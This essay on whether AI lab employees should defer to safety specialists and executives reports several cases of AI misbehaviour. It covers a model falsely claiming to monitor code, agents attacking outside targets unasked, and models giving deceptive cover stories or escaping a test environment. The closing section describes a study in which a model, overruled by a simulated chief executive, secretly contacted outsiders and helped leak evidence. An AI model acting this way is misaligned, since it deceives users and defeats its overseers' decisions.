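The share of staff who thought replacement was at least 50% likely barely changed, from 5 of 16 first answers in February to 5 of 18 in April, even though the April model was much stronger. Samples this small could have hidden a moderate change, but the stable share is another reason to doubt that the survey measured ability well.

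The survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing employees, based on conversations with them and observations of their work. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. It supported the judgment with examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model finished a task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement.

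These examples are useful because an outsider can check whether a competent researcher would make the same mistake. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limits, so they do not show how often it does well. The officer could draw on far more experience than 16 survey answers, but outsiders cannot examine that experience the way METR could examine the survey.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 in May, it did not run a survey. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the earlier conclusion still applied because Opus 4.8's overall capabilities were below those of Mythos Preview. This reasoning is sound if the earlier conclusion was right, but it makes the second determination depend on the first. Anthropic also stopped reporting the old automated tests and gave new examples of mistakes from about 5,600 sessions of internal use. In one, the model kept assuring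 a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was running.

In June, Anthropic rated its next model, Mythos 5, "well below" its human engineers at AI research, and said METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

The next Risk Report, in August, covered a model called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, Webull reported, and the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

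*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), describes CoBench, a new test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

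Unlike the February survey, CoBench has a stated threshold, so people can see whether a model has reached it. But it covers problems that had already been identified and solved, so it doesn't test choosing what to work on, which is a large part of research. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called the most capable model it had ever trained, also scored lower than Mythos Preview.

According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers were also starting to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic had asked the five people who said something similar to clarify their answers. By August, too many people were saying it to treat their answers as a misunderstanding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, could have asked for an external review of the new report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

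## What employees of AI companies can leave to safety specialists and executives

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

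A pretraining researcher normally relies on safety specialists to assess a model's dangers and on executives to decide whether to build it. Coxon believed what senior colleagues said about the danger but no longer accepted the executives' response to it.

### What Coxon did and did not allege

Coxon wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers admitted their fear in private but chose their words in the press "to sound sensible". He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

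As Stanciuc (2026) summarizes his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Stanciuc mentions no falsified test or broken law. Coxon objected to the direction of a whole industry, whereas Roger Boisjoly had warned NASA about a specific joint at a specific temperature.

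Some critics questioned Coxon's standing. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reprints a reply from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, who was surprised that Coxon had reached so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also notes that Coxon had moved from OpenAI only in July and did not work on alignment. These are fair reasons not to treat him as an expert on extinction, but they matter less to his report of what colleagues said in private, because he heard it firsthand and had spent three years at the two companies.

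Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, but weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, because he may have formed his view by listening to people like Hubinger.

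Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He had just published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that the industry should slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

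Under Amodei's proposal, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, then companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and finally governments would coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he still thought a pause was infeasible and undesirable.

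Coxon and Amodei therefore agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about what to do. An Anthropic engineer who deferred to Amodei and Hubinger about the danger would have concluded that it was serious, but still would not have known whether to keep building.

### Staff dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees had begun to organize before Coxon resigned. In July, the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed the petition by the day after its release, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

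The petition asked for the means to slow down without saying when to use them, so people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. Signers could also see who had signed before them, so the 1,224 signatures do not represent as many independent judgments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24%, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, and others may have feared for their careers.

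Researchers who are hard to replace also have influence inside the companies, but that does not make them right about politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for top researchers had driven their pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized, and employees said they had helped move the company toward accepting regulation. OpenAI replied that its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology.

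On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated company policies, including in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models (CNA, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information*, 2026). Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe.

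The three employees OpenAI says it fired for mishandling sensitive information had all posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The timing does not show that OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions. A company with dangerous models has to protect confidential information, and it may dismiss people who leak it regardless of what they have said in public. But most of the employees' colleagues cannot examine the evidence, and some may now avoid talking to outside evaluators even when they are allowed to.

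In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

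In the article, insiders with access to similar evidence disagree about whether to continue at all. The article can't establish how common each view is, because people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues.

### Four questions for an engineer

A release decision combines several judgments, and an engineer can defer on one without deferring on the rest.

| Question | Who has expertise | Track record | Agreement |
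|---|---|---|---|
| What did a test find? | The people who designed and ran it | Fairly good, since others can repeat the test and watch the model in use | Usually high about the result, lower about its meaning |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Alignment and security researchers, in part | None for the catastrophe itself | Very low |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Nobody, on technical grounds | Does not apply | Low |
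| Is racing better than stopping? | Nobody on the whole question; specialists in AI, security and foreign policy on parts of it | Poor, since nobody sees what the other choice would have led to | Low |

An engineer can usually defer to safety specialists about what a test found. When OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, a pretraining engineer had little reason to repeat their work, but could reasonably have asked what the tests covered. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a deceptive "cover story" for it. A specialist who was good at testing older models may therefore be less reliable with the newest ones.

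Specialists also know more than other staff about how a catastrophe might happen, but nobody can check their probabilities against past cases. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the decade passes without extinction, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should still be only about 53% confident in the second.

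Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that extinction risk can be analyzed without a historical frequency, but that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and what would change it. Someone forecasting extinction by 2030 has to show that dangerous abilities will exist by then, that someone will deploy them, and that they will defeat every safeguard. Experts can earn a track record by predicting the early steps. For example, evaluators can test in isolated networks whether models have reached the abilities Amodei described in his prediction about a swarm of agents. If he is right, that would be some reason to trust his view of what comes next, but little reason to trust a particular probability of extinction.

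Specialists have no more authority than anyone else on how much risk is acceptable, as philosophers who write about inductive risk have long argued. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei gives great weight to the cures AI might bring. Someone else could accept all his medical forecasts and still think the cures do not justify a 1% chance of extinction. Executives can legally decide for the company, but most of the people who would bear the risk do not work there and have had no say.

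Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not set the pace of AI development, since his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to want governments involved, but an engineer at Anthropic has a narrower decision to make. Even if they accept that executives have the right to set the company's acceptable-risk threshold, they may believe the threshold is wrong, and they must decide for themselves whether to keep working there.

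Whether racing is better than stopping depends on all the other questions and on what rivals would do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July petition that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

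Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays in the race and 12% if it leaves. Staying would then make the world safer, even though 10% is appallingly high. But if the company's presence makes its rivals hurry, and the chance would be 9% without it, the company should leave. The two cases differ by three percentage points, far less than the spread in estimates of the overall risk. An engineer who trusted Hubinger's figure completely would still not know which case was closer to the truth.

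### The case for deferring

Safety specialists and executives can see evidence that most employees cannot, such as reports of security incidents, tests of unreleased models and talks with governments. An engineer who learns from the news that a model escaped its test environment may not know which safeguards failed or whether the company has fixed them. This is why Hubinger's estimate deserves more weight than a pretraining researcher's, even if neither has a track record.

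Engineers who judge questions outside their field can overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Hamiel (2026) called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and thought working at AI companies had distorted Coxon's judgment. Hamiel did not have the insiders' evidence, but he is right that people can mistake a mood they share with colleagues for knowledge.

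A company cannot function if every employee reopens every decision. Curi reports that policymakers in Washington saw AI companies as inconsistent because they sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it, and that one source blamed researchers for having "neutered" OpenAI. An engineer who spends every week disputing the release policy also has less time to look for faults in the part of the model they understand best.

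These reasons support deferring about test results, and giving specialists' estimates extra weight. They do much less to support deferring about acceptable risk.

### Shared interests and selective hiring

Executives and many specialists own shares in their company or expect to, so they would lose a great deal of money if it stopped. An engineer who consults five colleagues with similar shares may get five answers with the same bias. By contrast, Coxon left before his first shares vested, according to paddo, so he seems to have given up money to say what he did. This is a reason to think he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

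AI companies may also have an interest in overstating the danger. Some skeptics think they do this to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is hard to explain as marketing.

The November 2025 post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, on the forum LessWrong, describes how a company could take risks that nearly all its staff would reject. Its example is a choice between a 10% chance of destroying the world and definitely losing a fifth of the company's market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because the end of the world is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy.

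An AI company could get its employees' agreement by hiring people who sincerely underestimate the danger. Suppose 100 equally skilled candidates have the following estimates of the danger, and the more worried ones are less likely to join. The figures are invented.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Candidates | Join the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 30 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 3 |

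The average estimate is 12.4% among the candidates but 4.8% among those who join, because the worried candidates go elsewhere and not because anyone has lied, learned anything or changed their mind. A new employee who asks around will find that most colleagues are calm, and may defer to them without realizing how this group was selected. Asking more colleagues will not correct the error, since they all joined in the same way.

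In a reply to the post, Gao called selective hiring "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that others leave because of stress. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not consider extinction a serious possibility. This was one employee's impression in 2025, and many people may have changed their minds because of the incidents of 2026. But it shows that two groups of insiders can see the same technology very differently.

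At Anthropic, selection may raise employees' estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe instead of lowering them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many of the company's recruits chose it for some responsible practice, so it probably attracts people who were already worried. The average opinion inside either company is therefore poor evidence of the actual likelihood. An engineer can learn more from the arguments of people who turned down a job at one of them, or who joined and changed their minds.

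The post's second mechanism is a coordination problem. If a company replaces anyone who refuses to do dangerous work, each employee can conclude that refusing would achieve nothing. Sometimes that is true of one person, but a hundred people refusing together would make a difference, especially if they are as hard to replace as Curi reports. A joint petition partly solves this problem because nobody has to object alone.

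The third is compartmentalization. A company can keep the facts needed to recognize a danger in separate teams that seldom talk. Gao did not think this mattered much, "at least not yet". He wrote that OpenAI had not often compartmentalized information, and that knowing more would not have changed whether most people were worried. He added that teams in any large company drift apart unless someone works to bring them together, and that getting them to talk is often not enough to change what they do.

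His doubt is plausible for general worries about extinction, which anyone at OpenAI could read about, but less reassuring for worries about a particular model. The test pilot's slow response in 2012 was not a secret inside Boeing, but the chief project engineer did not know about it.

Gao also wrote that safety specialists get more support for work that improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure in the current one. They may therefore know most about failures that are already visible and least about the catastrophes that other employees trust them to prevent. Before deferring, an engineer could ask them what they have had the time and computing power to study.

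Another commenter pointed out that employees often accept risky work because they think a less responsible company would take their employer's place. People at many AI companies seem to believe this, but they cannot all be right, because not every company can be more responsible than its average rival. Colleagues' agreement that the company should stay in the race is therefore especially weak evidence, since staff at the other companies hear the same thing from their colleagues.

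### Where employees can take a concern

An employee who decides not to defer can start with the company's own procedures. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff a way to report violations anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, a route to the board if a report concerned that executive, and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also let any employee report suspected violations or concerns about how the company applied the framework.

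These procedures suit an engineer who finds that someone skipped a required test. They are less useful to someone who, like Coxon, thinks the company's policy itself accepts too much risk. Boeing's engineers had a similar difficulty when they worried about MCAS but could not point to a broken rule.

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for better whistleblower protection. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated, according to The Hill. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

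California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their directors and officers at least every quarter.

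But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who finds that a model can help design a weapon would probably qualify. A pretraining researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast might not, both because of the job and because the warning is so general. The law therefore helps most with the first of the four questions, where specialists are already fairly trustworthy, and least with the last two.

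SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't protect reports to private evaluation organizations, so an employee who wants outside experts to look at a worrying result needs the company's permission to share it.

Embedded evaluators could make it easier for engineers to share a result without taking it outside the company. Under Amodei's plan, these evaluators would have employee-like access and would report incidents. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. The arrangement would work as an internal check only if the company told staff plainly what they may share and let the evaluators publish their findings without its approval.

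None of these channels gives employees a say in how much risk to accept. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that staff could press for an elected representative on the board or a works council, a formal body that advises management on employees' behalf. A representative could ask why executives chose a particular threshold and raise an employee's concern with the board without naming the employee. This seems worth trying, though the staff who elected the representative would have come through the same selective hiring and would own the same kind of shares.

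### AI models as objectors

AI companies may also get objections from their own models. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a study in which researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The model found conflicting results in a safety test of a forthcoming model and wrote to a simulated Amodei, who answered that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude replied that it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it helped a fictional junior employee leak the evidence. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, considered the behavior out of control even if the motives were ethical,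 and asked who would be accountable for it. He is right to worry, because a model that acts secretly after losing an argument is dangerous whenever it is mistaken, and thousands of copies could make the same mistake at once. A model that showed the conflicting results to everyone who had to sign off, and then took no further action, would be much safer and could still find evidence that busy people had missed. It would not be an independent check on a closely related model, though, because the two could share blind spots.
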